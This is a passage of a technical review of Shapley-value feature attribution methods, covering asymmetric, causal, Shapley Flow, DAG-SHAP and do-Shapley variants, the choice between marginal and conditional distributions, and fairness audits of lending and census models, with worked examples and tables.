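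One argument against symmetry concerns redundant features. If $x_1$ completely determines $x_2$, both carry the same information about the prediction, and symmetry forces them to share the credit equally. But someone who knows that $x_1$ is the cause might prefer to give it all the credit.

The usual ordering puts known causes before their effects, which favors root causes. It produced the attributions $(8,2)$ for $f=10x_2$ with $x_1$ causing $x_2$. Allowing only the reverse order favors immediate causes and gives $(0,10)$. Frye, Rowat and Feige use a variant of this second scheme to test whether a sensitive attribute such as gender affects a decision through anything other than the variables accepted as legitimate grounds for it.

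Only a little causal knowledge is necessary. Frye, Rowat and Feige trained a neural network on US census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and required only that age, sex, native country and race come before the other eight features. Averaged over many people, sex had a small conditional Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, accounting for about 3 percentage points of the model's accuracy. The model had learned little from sex beyond what marital status, relationship, occupation and working hours also revealed, but sex predicted those features well.

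Conditioning causes less trouble in asymmetric Shapley values than in ordinary conditional ones. When causes always join first, the known features are never effects of the dropped ones, so no information flows from effect to cause. If there is also no hidden common cause, the conditional and causal value functions agree on every set that occurs in the allowed orders. They disagree when a hidden cause affects both $x_1$ and $x_2$. Neither feature then has to precede the other, and asymmetric Shapley values still give $x_1$ its conditional credit of 4, although setting $x_1$ would not change $x_2$. Heskes and colleagues therefore treat the orders and the value function as separate choices, and recommend the causal value function whichever orders are used.

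#### A causal link of zero strength

They also show that asymmetric values can change abruptly. Take two independent features that are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a model that outputs 1 if they differ and 0 if they agree (the XOR function). The average output is 1/2. For the input $(0,0)$ the output is 0, and knowing either feature alone leaves the expected output at 1/2. Whichever feature is added second therefore contributes $-1/2$, and the Shapley values are $-1/4$ each under all three distributions.

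Now suppose we declare that $x_1$ causes $x_2$ with a strength of zero. This changes no probabilities, so the symmetric values, including the causal ones, stay at $(-1/4,-1/4)$. But the asymmetric values change to $(0,-1/2)$ because $x_2$ now always joins second.

The jump also occurs when the link is weak but not exactly zero. If the features agree in 55% of cases instead of 50%, the causal values are $(-0.25,-0.20)$, close to their original values, while the asymmetric values are $(0,-0.45)$. A user who is unsure whether a weak causal link exists would therefore get very different asymmetric explanations depending on whether they include it. Heskes and colleagues still think asymmetric values may be preferable when the features follow a clear sequence in time.

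### Credit for arrows instead of features

Wang and colleagues think the problem comes from giving each feature a single number. In their view, asymmetric values ignore the direct effects of features further down the graph, while causal values split credit between causes and their effects. In the chain with $f=10x_2$, setting $x_1$ moves the prediction by 8, but $x_1$ gets a causal value of only 4 because $x_2$ is also included as a feature.

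Shapley Flow assigns credit to the arrows of the causal graph, each of which carries a value from one feature to the next. All arrows start with the values of a background input, and the method switches them one at a time to the values of the input being explained. Whenever a change reaches the output, every arrow on the path it took gets credit for it. The final attributions are averages over the possible orders in which a search through the graph can follow the arrows.

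For the chain with $f=10x_2$, write $x_2=0.8x_1+u$, where $u$ is everything else that affects $x_2$. At $(1,1)$, $u$ is 0.2. With a background of zeros, the credits are:

| Arrow | Credit |
|---|---|
| $x_1\to x_2$ | 8 |
| $u\to x_2$ | 2 |
| $x_2\to f$ | 10 |

The attribution flowing into $x_2$ equals the attribution flowing out. Cutting the graph just before the model gives the marginal attributions, $(0,10)$, and cutting it just after the sources gives the asymmetric attributions, $(8,2)$. Wang and colleagues argue that the two sides draw the boundary of "the model" in different places. I find this the most helpful way to picture the disagreement, at least between marginal and asymmetric values.

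They tested the method on linear models, where they could compute the direct and indirect effect of every feature. One dataset held 18 demographic and laboratory measurements for 9,932 people, and the other came from random graphs with ten nodes. The average errors were:

| Method | Direct, health data | Direct, random graphs | Indirect, health data | Indirect, random graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
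| Marginal | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Conditional | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Asymmetric | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Shapley Flow | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

A method that gives each feature one number cannot match two different quantities, so only Shapley Flow could have scored zero in every column. The table, which does not include the causal values of Heskes and colleagues, confirms that Shapley Flow computes what it should.

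In a nonlinear model of survival on the same health data, a person aged 40 was compared with a background person aged 35. The marginal attribution to age was 0.10 and the asymmetric one 0.16, both toward earlier death. The conditional attribution was $-0.26$, as if being older protected this person. The person's serum magnesium level is typical of people older than 40, so when magnesium enters the coalition before age, learning the person's true age lowers the predicted risk. The conditional attribution correctly describes what the person's age reveals, but it would mislead a reader who wants to know what ageing does.

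#### Edge intervention

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, also assign credit to arrows but end with one number per feature. They fix the value passed along one arrow and leave the feature's other arrows unchanged. They average over the orders in which a feature's incoming arrows come before its outgoing ones, then add up the credits of its outgoing arrows. They call the result DAG-SHAP, after the directed acyclic graph it requires.

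They object that Shapley Flow's credits do not add up to the prediction when summed over features, and in the chain example the outgoing credits of $x_1$ and $x_2$ do total 18 instead of 10. They also object that Shapley Flow cannot recognize what an intermediate feature contributes on its own. This objection is weaker, because Wang and colleagues handle the problem by adding a source such as $u$ to each feature.

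One criticism of asymmetric values is that a cause never gets credit for acting together with its effects. In the XOR example, $x_1$ gets nothing although it matters as much to the output as $x_2$. Edge intervention helps because the arrow from $x_1$ to the output can come after the arrow from $x_2$. With the zero-strength link in place, DAG-SHAP gives $(-1/6,-1/3)$, which lies between the symmetric and asymmetric answers, so it reduces the jump but does not remove it.

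Sun and colleagues argue against the causal values with another small example. Let $x_1$ be uniform between 0 and 1, let $x_2$ be $x_1$ plus a second draw from the same distribution, and let the model return the larger of the two. For the input $(1,2)$ they report causal attributions of $(0.75,1.25)$ and DAG-SHAP attributions of $(1.5,0.5)$. They consider the causal result misleading because $x_1$ helps to produce $x_2$ and so deserves more. Both results are measured from an output of 0 when nothing is known, but the average output is 1. Measured from the average, the causal attributions are $(0.25,0.75)$ and the DAG-SHAP attributions are $(0.5,0.5)$, so the methods still differ but neither gives $x_1$ the larger share.

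In the experiments, DAG-SHAP had the smallest error on every dataset. With neural networks, its error on census data was 0.12, against 0.21 for the causal values. On wage data it was 0.08, and the marginal values had the next-smallest error, 0.27. Error was measured against a benchmark that splits each cause into copies with one outgoing arrow each and computes asymmetric causal values for the copies. Because this benchmark gives each arrow separate credit by construction, the results mostly show that DAG-SHAP computes that credit accurately.

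### From the prediction to the outcome

All the methods so far explain a model's output. Jung, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2022), in *On Measuring Causal Contributions via do-interventions*, replace it with the real outcome $Y$:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[Y\mid do(X_S=x_S)\big]$$

They call the resulting attributions do-Shapley values. In their example, a video streaming company wants to know how sales calls, discounts, reported bugs and other factors contribute to keeping a customer. The company cannot find the effect of a different discount by changing an input and reading the output, as it could with a model, so it has to infer the effect from records. If $Y$ is the output of a model, do-Shapley values are the same as causal Shapley values.

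Jung and colleagues prove that do-Shapley values are the only attributions that satisfy four conditions. The contributions must add up to the joint effect of all the features, variables that do not affect $Y$ must get zero, variables with the same effects must get the same credit, and the contributions of any subset must approximate the effect of setting that subset.

They also tested whether one can recover do-Shapley values from observational data, given the correct graph. In simulations on three graphs, their estimates came close to the true ranking, with rank correlations of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.93, where 1 means the same ranking and $-1$ the reverse. Conditional Shapley values had correlations of $-0.28$, $-0.74$ and 0.52 with the true do-Shapley values, which is not surprising because they measure a different quantity.

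Explaining the outcome and explaining the prediction can give opposite impressions even when the causal model is known. Suppose a blood reading $x_1$ equals the severity of a disease plus a disturbance $x_2$, and a program estimates the severity as $x_1-x_2$. All averages are zero. For a reading of 3 and a disturbance of 1, the program predicts 2, and the causal attributions for this prediction are 2.5 to the reading and $-0.5$ to the disturbance. The do-Shapley values, which explain the severity itself, are both zero because neither the reading nor the disturbance causes the disease.

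*cc-Shapley* (2026) reports this pattern for a model fitted to simulated data and describes the negative causal value as false. It is false as a statement about the disease, but the program does subtract $x_2$. Janzing and Blöbaum, who argued for the marginal version when explaining a program, also co-wrote the do-Shapley paper. These positions are consistent if explaining a program and explaining the world are treated as separate tasks.

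### When the graph is unknown or wrong

The most common objection to all these methods is that they need causal knowledge few users have. Frye, Rowat and Feige concede that the full causal model is almost never available, since datasets often contain hundreds or thousands of features. Cheng and colleagues count $m$ judgements to say how each of $m$ features relates to the outcome, but about $m^2/2$ to specify a complete causal graph. With 100 features, that is 100 judgements against about 5,000. For example, biologists may know that genes affect a protein without knowing how the genes affect one another.

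A partial causal order requires less knowledge than a complete graph, and in some fields parts of it are uncontroversial, such as the season's effect on temperature. Wang and colleagues, whose method needs a complete graph, argue that other methods already make causal assumptions without stating them. This is a good reply to anyone who reads marginal attributions as effects in the world, but not to Janzing and colleagues, who assume only that a program's inputs cause its output. Wang and colleagues also describe their own graph for the health data as an oversimplification.

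#### Effects that data cannot reveal

Even a correct graph may not be enough to determine the causal attributions. Suppose $x_1$ causes $x_2$ and a hidden variable also affects both. Setting $x_1$ to 1 raises $x_2$ by $a$, and the hidden variable accounts for the rest of their 0.8 correlation. For $f=10x_2$ at $(1,1)$, the causal attributions are $(5a,\,10-5a)$. They are $(4,6)$ if $a$ is 0.8 and $(1.5,8.5)$ if it is 0.3, but the data on $x_1$ and $x_2$ look the same in both cases.

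The chain-graph formula avoids this difficulty by assuming that hidden common causes can exist within a group but not between groups. It therefore treats all the dependence of a later group on an earlier one as causal. In the example, it would return $(4,6)$ whatever the value of $a$.

Jung and colleagues instead give a condition under which the data determine every value. The condition is that no hidden common cause, or chain of them, links a variable to one it directly causes or links the outcome to any other variable. A computer can check this quickly for a given graph. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* likewise assumes a known graph in which the data determine the effect of setting every subset of features.

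*Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) relaxes this requirement by proving that identifying the effect of setting each variable on its own is enough. This greatly reduces the number of effects to identify when there are many features, but it does not help here because the effect of setting $x_1$ alone is not identified.

#### Learning the graph from data

In *Causal SHAP*, Ng, Wang and colleagues (2025) try to do without expert knowledge. They use the PC algorithm, which starts with a link between every pair of variables, removes links where statistical tests find independence, and then works out the direction of as many of the remaining links as it can. A second algorithm, IDA, estimates the strength of each causal effect. Ng and colleagues draw values for the dropped features according to this graph, multiply each feature's attribution by its share of the total causal effect on the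 outcome, and rescale the results to add up to the right total.

In a simulated dataset, smoking and stress raised the risk of lung cancer and also led people to drink more coffee, which had no effect on the risk. Causal SHAP assigned coffee a value of zero, while Kernel SHAP, which computes the marginal version, assigned it 1.95. Ng and colleagues count this as a success, but the trained model did use coffee, since a marginal attribution is nonzero only if the model's output responds to the feature. Causal SHAP's result doesn't show this because its weights depend on what causes the disease, not on what the model does. The causal values of Heskes and colleagues would still include coffee's direct effect on the prediction.

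The rescaling can also reverse the meaning of an explanation. Suppose two features have attributions of 10 and $-8$ before weighting, for a total of 2, and causal weights of 0.3 and 0.7. The weighted values are 3 and $-5.6$, which add up to $-2.6$. Restoring the total of 2 means multiplying both by about $-0.77$, which gives $-2.3$ and 4.3, so both features change sign.

Ng and colleagues compared Causal SHAP with other methods on two medical datasets. They added features to a model's input in the order of their attributions and measured how well the model separated patients with a disease from those without it. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, Causal SHAP scored 0.8594 for irritable bowel syndrome and 0.6271 for colorectal cancer. The best competing scores were 0.8589 and 0.6263. Scores varied by about 0.02 across five runs, so these differences are too small to show that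 any method is better.

A learned graph can be wrong, and Causal SHAP has no way to show when it is. The PC algorithm assumes that there are no hidden variables, and in the two-feature Gaussian example it could not determine which feature is the cause. IDA then returns one effect for each possible graph, here 0.8 and 0, and Causal SHAP uses their average, 0.4, which would be wrong whichever feature is the cause. In both simulated tests the PC algorithm had recovered the true graph, so the tests don't measure how much error a wrong graph causes. Ng and colleagues leave uncertainty about the graph to future work.

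### Do people find causal explanations more natural?

Heskes and colleagues claim, based on psychological and philosophical theories, that causal Shapley values fit the way people think. However, these theories support different versions of the values. Some researchers hold that people judge causes by imagining several scenarios, which Heskes and colleagues think matches averaging over all feature orders. Others suggest that when events follow one another in time, people mainly credit or blame the root cause, which is closer to asymmetric values.

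They did not test the claim on people, and wrote that user studies should establish how well causal explanations meet practitioners' needs. The main experiments on Shapley Flow, DAG-SHAP and Causal SHAP do not test this either, since they measure model performance or agreement with computed benchmarks. A suitable test could simply show people the two 13-degree days and ask why the model predicted about the same number of rentals for both.

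## The case for choosing the distribution by the question asked

Lundberg and Lee started the dispute in 2017 by defining SHAP with one distribution and computing it with another. *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, which they wrote with Chen and another colleague in 2020, recommends marginal values to people who want to know how a particular model behaves, and conditional values to people who want to learn about the world through a model. The paper calls marginal values "true to the model" and conditional values "true to the data".

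They think the goal in most applications is to explain the model itself, so they consider marginal values the best choice for most users. They tested the proposal on one task for each of the two purposes, using linear models for both.

### Lowering a predicted risk

For the model-focused task, they trained a logistic regression on LendingClub data to predict whether a borrower would default. The model's log odds of default, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of default, are a weighted sum of the features. They ranked each applicant's features by their Shapley values, then replaced up to ten of the applicant's values with population averages, one at a time in ranked order. A good ranking should make the predicted log odds fall quickly, and they fell much faster with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one.

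If the attributions divide up the log odds, this result follows from algebra. The marginal attribution to feature $j$ is $\beta_j(x_j-\mathbb{E}[X_j])$, and replacing $x_j$ with its average lowers the log odds by exactly that amount. The marginal ranking therefore orders the features from largest fall to smallest, so no other ranking can lower the log odds more after any number of replacements.

For example, take the score $10x_2+3x_3$. Let $x_1$ have a correlation of 0.8 with $x_2$, let $x_3$ be independent of both, and let all averages be 0. At the input $(1,1,1)$ the attributions are:

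| Version | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| Conditional | 4 | 6 | 3 |

Two replacements lower the score by 13 when they follow the marginal ranking, but by only 10 when they follow the conditional ranking, because the second replacement then changes $x_1$, which the model ignores. Like the experiments of Janzing and colleagues and of Aas and colleagues, the test uses one version's own definition as its standard.

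The guarantee no longer holds when features interact. Suppose three independent features have averages of 0 and the model is $x_1x_2+0.6x_3$. At $(1,1,1)$ the attributions are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6 under every version, so someone following the ranking would replace $x_3$ first. Replacing $x_3$ with 0 lowers the output by 0.6, while replacing $x_1$ with 0 would have lowered it by 1.

An attribution can also mislead a person about how to change their score. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar and colleagues describe a model with a single feature, $f(x)=2-(x-1)^2$, where $x$ has mean 0 and variance 1. Somebody with $x=1$ gets a score of 2, and the average score is 0, so the feature's attribution is 2. This person might conclude that raising $x$ would raise the score, but the score is already at its maximum. The choice of distribution makes no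 difference here because the model has only one feature.

Chen and colleagues motivate their test with rejected applicants who want to know what they would have to change to get a loan. But the test changes one input and holds the others fixed, which is what marginal values describe by definition. *Shapley Explanations*, an online review of these methods, distinguishes between an applicant asking what would happen if they resubmitted the form with a higher income and one asking what would happen if they earned more. The answers differ if a raise would also change other inputs, such as savings.

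In the example above, suppose $x_1$ causes $x_2$. An applicant who lowers $x_1$ to its average then also lowers $x_2$ from 1 to 0.2, and the score falls by 8, yet this change comes last in the marginal ranking. If $x_2$ causes $x_1$ instead, changing $x_1$ does not change the score, so $x_1$ should not rank ahead of $x_3$, as it does in the conditional ranking. Giving good advice therefore requires the kind of causal knowledge that causal values use. The advice must also leave out features that applicants cannot change, such as age.

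The experiment supports a narrower use of marginal values. An engineer who wants to know which columns of a form most affect a linear score can edit those columns independently, and the marginal ranking identifies the most effective edits.

### Finding the genes behind a drug response

The other task uses measurements of gene activity in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Biologists want to know which genes determine how a patient's cells respond to a drug. Nobody knows the full answer for real drugs, so Chen and colleagues simulated a response. They picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random and defined the response as the sum of those genes' activity plus Gaussian noise. They then fitted a lasso model, explained its predictions for many patients, and ranked the genes by the average size of their attributions.

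At each position in the ranking, the conditional values recovered more of the 40 genes than the marginal values did. Both were better than a random ranking, which would place about four of the 40 among the first 100.

The difference arises because the lasso tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and set the coefficients of the others to zero. Suppose the response depends on gene 1, but the lasso keeps gene 2, a neighbouring gene whose correlation with gene 1 is 0.8, giving the model $10x_2$. The marginal attribution to gene 1 is zero, so it drops to the bottom of the ranking. Its conditional attribution at $(1,1)$ is 4, so it ranks above genes with zero attribution.

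The same sharing is harmful when the lasso has picked the right gene, because the neighbour that has no effect on the response then gets the 4 points. Conditional values could therefore have done worse overall. The gene experiment is more informative than the loan experiment because the definitions alone do not determine which ranking is better. A laboratory choosing genes for further tests may also accept some false leads to miss fewer true ones.

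The evidence still comes from one dataset and a simulated response in which the genes' effects add up. Real responses may depend on interactions between genes or on unmeasured genes. "True to the data" is also too generous a name for the conditional values, because if the lasso misses a gene and everything correlated with it, the gene gets no conditional credit either.

#### Changing the model instead of the explanation

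Chen and colleagues then got much the same benefit by replacing the lasso with an elastic net, a linear model that spreads its coefficients over correlated features, and computing marginal values for it. These values recovered more of the true genes than the lasso's marginal values did, and about as many as the lasso's conditional values.

When two genes are identical, the elastic net spreads credit equally between them. The coefficients $(10,0)$ and $(5,5)$ give the same predictions. The lasso penalizes the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, which is 10 in both cases. The elastic net also penalizes the sum of their squares, which is 100 for $(10,0)$ and 50 for $(5,5)$, so the equal split has the lower penalty. With that split, the marginal attributions at $(1,1)$ are $(5,5)$, the same as the conditional attributions for either model.

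The elastic net was also much faster, taking seconds to tune and fit, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours on a 2018 laptop. Biologists already favour the elastic net for this kind of work, partly because they usually interpret a linear model by reading its coefficients. Like marginal values, coefficients give no credit to a correlated gene that the model leaves out, so correlated genes share credit only if the model spreads its weight across them.

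This result weakens the rule that questions about the data call for conditional values. A researcher can use marginal values for the same questions by choosing a suitable model. An auditor who receives a bank's finished model doesn't have this option. Chen and colleagues leave open whether either approach works as well for nonlinear models.

They also suggest avoiding the choice by rewriting the model in terms of independent factors, for which the marginal and conditional versions agree. But the $10x_2$ example shows that these factors can be chosen in more than one way. Writing $x_2=0.8x_1+u$, as in the Shapley Flow example, gives 8 points to $x_1$ and 2 to $u$ at $(1,1)$. Writing $x_1=0.8x_2+w$, with $w$ independent of $x_2$, gives all 10 points to $x_2$. The factors in each pair are independent, so somebody still has to choose between the pairs, and that choice affects the explanation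 as much as the choice of distribution did.

### A menu or a defect?

Kumar and colleagues find neither marginal nor conditional values satisfactory and call the choice between them a catch-22. Computing marginal values means running the model on inputs unlike any it has seen. Conditional values require modelling how all the features relate to one another, and they depend on which features one counts.

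Their argument about counting features starts with two features, $A$ and $B$, and adds a third, $C$, that always equals $B$. Suppose $A$ and $B$ are independent with averages of 0, the model is their product, and both equal 1. Neither feature alone changes the expected output, so the credit for the prediction of 1 goes to whichever completes the pair:

| Features listed | $A$ | $B$ | $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|
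| $A$ and $B$ | 1/2 | 1/2 | – |
| $A$, $B$ and $C$ | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

With the copy on the list, $A$ comes last in a third of the orders and second in another third. It completes the pair in all of these, so the credit for $B$ and $C$ adds up to 1/3, and grouping the copies does not restore the original 1/2. Kumar and colleagues point out that if $B$ were a sensitive attribute and $C$ an innocent feature that matched it perfectly, two fairness audits of the same model could report different numbers.

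Other objections apply to every version. When a model multiplies independent features that each have an average of 0, each feature gets an equal share of the output, regardless of the feature's value. For the product $x_1x_2$ at $(10,\,0.1)$, the output is 1 and each feature gets 0.5.

They also doubt that people would choose well among the options. They cite a study in which many data scientists misunderstood what SHAP output represents but still used it to decide whether a model was ready for deployment.

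Chen and colleagues answered in 2020 that having two versions is not a critical flaw, because each is meaningful in its proper context. They added in their 2022 survey that the problem is not specific to Shapley values, since many other explanation methods also have to decide how to treat missing features, and even ordinary linear regression can produce different coefficients with equal accuracy when features are correlated.

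That is a good reply to anyone who hopes to avoid choosing a distribution by switching methods. It doesn't answer the objections about duplicated features, products or advice, which remain after a user has picked a distribution. The two sides agree more on procedure than their conclusions suggest. Kumar and colleagues want explanation methods that start from specific uses, and they accept Shapley values in narrow settings where the numbers have a clear interpretation. Chen and colleagues also start from the use, but they think such settings are common.

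### Which question goes with which distribution

Several later works try to match distributions to purposes. They assign them as follows:

| Source | Marginal | Conditional | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, 2020 | how a particular model behaves, including advice to applicants | how the world behaves | not covered |
| Chen and colleagues, 2022 | the model's functional form | the information the model depends on | set aside, since the causal graph is rarely known |
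| *Shapley Explanations* | any question about the model | associations in the world | interventions and what-ifs in the world |
| Raskutti and colleagues | no separate category | statistical relevance | causal relevance |
| Sarpong and Commey | default for data in tables | an addition when the correlation is structural | causal claims |
| Günther and colleagues | whether a doctor should trust a prediction | not covered | not covered |

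The 2020 paper and the 2022 survey give mostly the same account of marginal values, as describing how a program uses its inputs, but differ on what conditional values describe. In the 2020 paper they describe a mechanism in the world, whereas in the 2022 survey they describe the model's "informational dependencies", meaning what each feature reveals about the model's output. The later description is more accurate, because the conditional values of a badly fitted model still describe that model rather than the world.

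*Shapley Explanations* says that the dispute over reference distributions persists because each side assumes everyone is asking its own kind of question. It accepts the argument of Janzing and colleagues for questions about the program, and objects only to extending it to questions about the world. It adds that predicting the effects of a change in general requires a causal graph, while working out what would have happened to a particular person also requires the equations behind the graph.

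#### What "causal" refers to

Raskutti and colleagues ask researchers to state what it would mean for a feature to be irrelevant before choosing a method. A feature might be irrelevant because it has no association with the outcome, because it adds no information beyond the other features, because the program doesn't use it, or because changing it in the world would have no effect. They call each of these statements a null importance, after the null hypotheses of statistics.

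Their scheme has no separate category for the marginal version. In a test on images of handwritten digits, they ran Kernel SHAP with 100 background images, which computes marginal values, but wrote the value function with the do-operator and classed the result as causal. That label is defensible if the operator acts on the program's inputs, as it does for Janzing and colleagues. But the scheme's definition of causal relevance concerns a feature's effect on the outcome, so a reader who follows it could mistake an ordinary marginal explanation for evidence about causes in the world.

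#### When a match is not enough

Raskutti and colleagues also show that even with the right value function, a Shapley value may not answer the question, because it combines what can be learned from a feature alone with what the feature adds once others are known.

One test used simulated data in which features formed causal chains, so the earlier features in a chain added nothing once the last one was known. SAGE, which uses Shapley values to divide a model's accuracy among its features, did worse on the chains than any other method tested because it credited those earlier features. MinShap, a variant that uses a feature's smallest contribution instead of its average, avoided this error. However, it gave every feature zero when the outcome depended only on interactions, since no feature in an interaction helps on its own.

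A Shapley value of zero can also mislead. In a linear model, a feature at its average has a marginal Shapley value of zero, however heavily the model depends on it. Someone who wants to know whether a loan model uses income at all should therefore look at more than one applicant.

#### Fairness audits

The disagreement over matching matters most for fairness, where supporters of both the marginal and the conditional version claim to serve the auditor. Raskutti and colleagues help to explain why by treating standards of fairness as different claims about when a protected attribute is irrelevant:

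- Demographic parity requires that predictions have no statistical association with the attribute.
- Counterfactual fairness requires that setting the attribute to a different value would not change the predictions.
- Individual fairness requires similar predictions for similar people, which they interpret as a program whose output does not respond to the attribute itself.

These standards correspond roughly to the conditional, causal and marginal versions, in that order. A lender whose program does not use gender as an input could meet the last standard and fail the first. The question "Is this model fair?" is therefore too vague to determine a distribution, and an auditor has to know which standard applies. Some standards match none of the three versions. Equalized odds, for example, requires that predictions be independent of the attribute among people with the same true outcome, such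 as borrowers who repaid.

### Putting the choice in the explanation

Matching a distribution to a question helps only if the reader of an explanation knows which distribution it uses. Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist of ten items that any study using such attributions should report, including the reference data, the value function, and the known ways the method can fail in that setting.

They also suggest that when two explanations conflict, one should first check that both explain the same output in terms of the same features, then compare the value functions and reference data, and then measure the approximation error. A conflict counts as a real disagreement between methods only if none of these checks accounts for it. For example, the explanations $(0,10)$ and $(4,6)$ of the same $10x_2$ prediction differ because they use different value functions.

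For tabular data, they recommend the marginal version by default and suggest also discussing the conditional one when features have a meaningful structural relationship, such as when one column is a function of another. Chen and colleagues would instead start by asking what the explanation is for.

The checklist comes with a sample report on a credit model with 14 features. The report lists the marginal value function, the 1,000 reference cases drawn from the training data, and a correlation of 0.71 between income and the debt-to-income ratio. It also includes a warning that marginal values understate the joint effect of these two features. This warning does not hold in general, because Miroshnikov and colleagues proved that marginal and conditional values give a group of features the same total under certain conditions.

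Günther and colleagues want explanations to come with cards that state plainly which conclusions a reader may draw. This makes the provider responsible for preventing misreadings. The card for a doctor builds on their plot of marginal values for age among similar heart patients. It adds the range of changes in the prediction when only the age entered for any of these patients changes. If that range is wide, the doctor should not read the attributions as the effect of age on the prediction. Günther and colleagues add that people often make the mistake of thinking marginal values reveal relationships in the real world.

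The card for a rejected loan applicant gives a counterfactual explanation instead of Shapley values. This kind of explanation names a similar input that would have received a different decision. The applicant is advised to open a savings account and build up 100 Deutsche Marks. The advice holds as long as the applicant does not open a checking account, but according to the card, a new job or a change in the number of dependants could alter the decision.

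This choice supports the view of Kumar and colleagues, who also point to counterfactual explanations as a method designed for people who want a different result. It addresses part of the weakness in the loan experiment, since the card includes a warning that other facts about applicants may change along the way. The card does not predict those changes, because doing so would still require causal knowledge.

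Günther and colleagues argue that such cards could help providers comply with the European Union's AI Act. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organizations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The requirement applies from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from August 2, 2028 to those built into regulated products.

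## Whether a feature the model never reads should get credit

Let $x_1$ be a loan applicant's age and $x_2$ the length of their credit history, which tends to grow with age. The lender's program computes the score as $10x_2$ and never receives the age. If the two features have a correlation of 0.8, an applicant one standard deviation above average on both gets a marginal attribution of 0 for age and a conditional attribution of 4.

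Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, uses the same two features to illustrate a problem in US lending law. Credit history helps predict repayment, but it may stand in for age, which is a prohibited basis for lending decisions. The law recognizes two kinds of discrimination: disparate treatment, which is using a protected attribute or a stand-in for it to make decisions, and disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral-looking process produces unequal results for different groups.

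An auditor could use the attribution of 0 to clear a lender whose program uses credit history as a proxy for age, or use the attribution of 4 to implicate a lender who uses credit history only because it predicts repayment. In the gene experiment, giving credit to unread features helped to recover genes that the lasso had dropped. A false lead there required only a further test, whereas in an audit it would mean wrongly accusing a lender.

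*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) gives the usual interpretation of a high Shapley value for age or race, which is that the attribute plays a substantial role in the decision. This is reasonable for a marginal value, but a conditional value can be high even for an attribute the model never receives.

### A network that stopped responding to sex

Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on 1994 US census records of about 49,000 people. It used 13 features, including sex, to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. It was right for 85% of the people in the test set, compared with 76% for always guessing the more common answer.

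They then trained the network further with a penalty added to its usual loss for each person:

$$\alpha\,\big|f(x\text{ with sex}=1)-f(x\text{ with sex}=0)\big|$$

The penalty, with $\alpha=3$, pushes the network toward giving the same output whichever sex is entered. The new network made the same prediction as the original for 98.5% of people and was equally accurate. The average marginal value for sex fell to zero, while the conditional value barely changed. Frye and colleagues conclude that marginal values can hide a model's dependence on a sensitive attribute.

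The marginal value's fall to zero is unsurprising, because the penalty targets almost the same quantity. More interestingly, the network lost no accuracy. It may have shifted its weight onto other census features that reveal a lot about sex, such as marital status and relationship, or the original network may have relied on sex for only a few predictions. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

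The agreement rate also doesn't show whose predictions changed. If the 1.5% who were affected all belonged to a group making up a third of the sample, the retraining changed 4.5% of that group's predictions.

The conditional value has a different weakness as evidence of bias. Men and women in the data had different incomes, so any accurate model's predictions will tend to differ by sex, whichever features it reads. We should therefore expect a conditional value for sex well above zero here, even if the developer took every care to avoid stand-ins for sex.

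Developers can also design an explanation to mislead, as Kumar and colleagues warn in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, so an auditor should not rely on an explanation alone.

### Body mass index in a model without it

Chen and colleagues used US health survey data on 25,535 people to predict death within five years. Their linear model took age, income ratio, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference as inputs. They left out body mass index, so the model never read it.

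The marginal value for body mass index was zero. Conditional values computed for only the four inputs looked much like the marginal ones. Adding body mass index to the list of features to explain, without changing the model, gave it credit and made the other features relatively less important.

They suggest that conditional values could reveal when a model depends on a sensitive feature that its developer has removed, but acknowledge that simpler methods, such as checking correlations, can find stand-ins for that feature.

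The lending example shows how much the list matters. With credit history alone on the list, it gets all 10 points. Adding age reduces it to 6. Now suppose the auditor's spreadsheet has $k$ columns that all record age in some form, such as year of birth. Credit history joins first in one order out of every $k+1$ and then adds 10. In all other orders, an age column has already raised the expected score to 8, so credit history adds only 2:

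$$\phi_{\text{history}}=\frac{10+2k}{k+1},\qquad \phi_{\text{each age column}}=\frac{8}{k+1}$$

| Age columns listed | Credit history | Each age column | Age columns together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 4.67 | 2.67 | 5.33 |
| 9 | 2.8 | 0.8 | 7.2 |

As more age columns are added, each one gets less credit, but their total grows. An auditor who fails any program in which an age column gets more than 3 points would fail this one with one age column and pass it with two. One remedy is to treat all the age columns as a single player, which always gives age 4 points. But the auditor still has to decide which other unread attributes to list, and adding race or sex could shift the credit again.

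Marginal values don't have this problem. An unread feature contributes nothing, whatever order the features are added in, so listing it leaves every other attribution unchanged. Causal values change only if the added feature influences something that the model reads. Adding age would therefore change them, but adding a consequence of credit history would not. Kumar and colleagues find that asymmetric Shapley values are similarly stable when the added feature duplicates a listed one and is known to be an effect of that one.

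### Standing in for age, or merely correlated with it

A conditional value also can't show why a correlated feature is useful to the model. Suppose two lenders each fit a linear model to past repayment, using only credit history ($x_2$) as input. In the first lender's data, repayment equals $10x_1$, where $x_1$ is age. Credit history predicts repayment only because it correlates with age, and the fitted score is $8x_2$. In the second lender's data, repayment equals $10x_2$ and age has no effect of its own, so the fitted score is $10x_2$.

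| Repayment depends on | Score | Conditional value for age at $(1,1)$ | Coefficient of credit history once age is in the regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| age | $8x_2$ | 3.2 | 0 |
| credit history | $10x_2$ | 4 | 10 |

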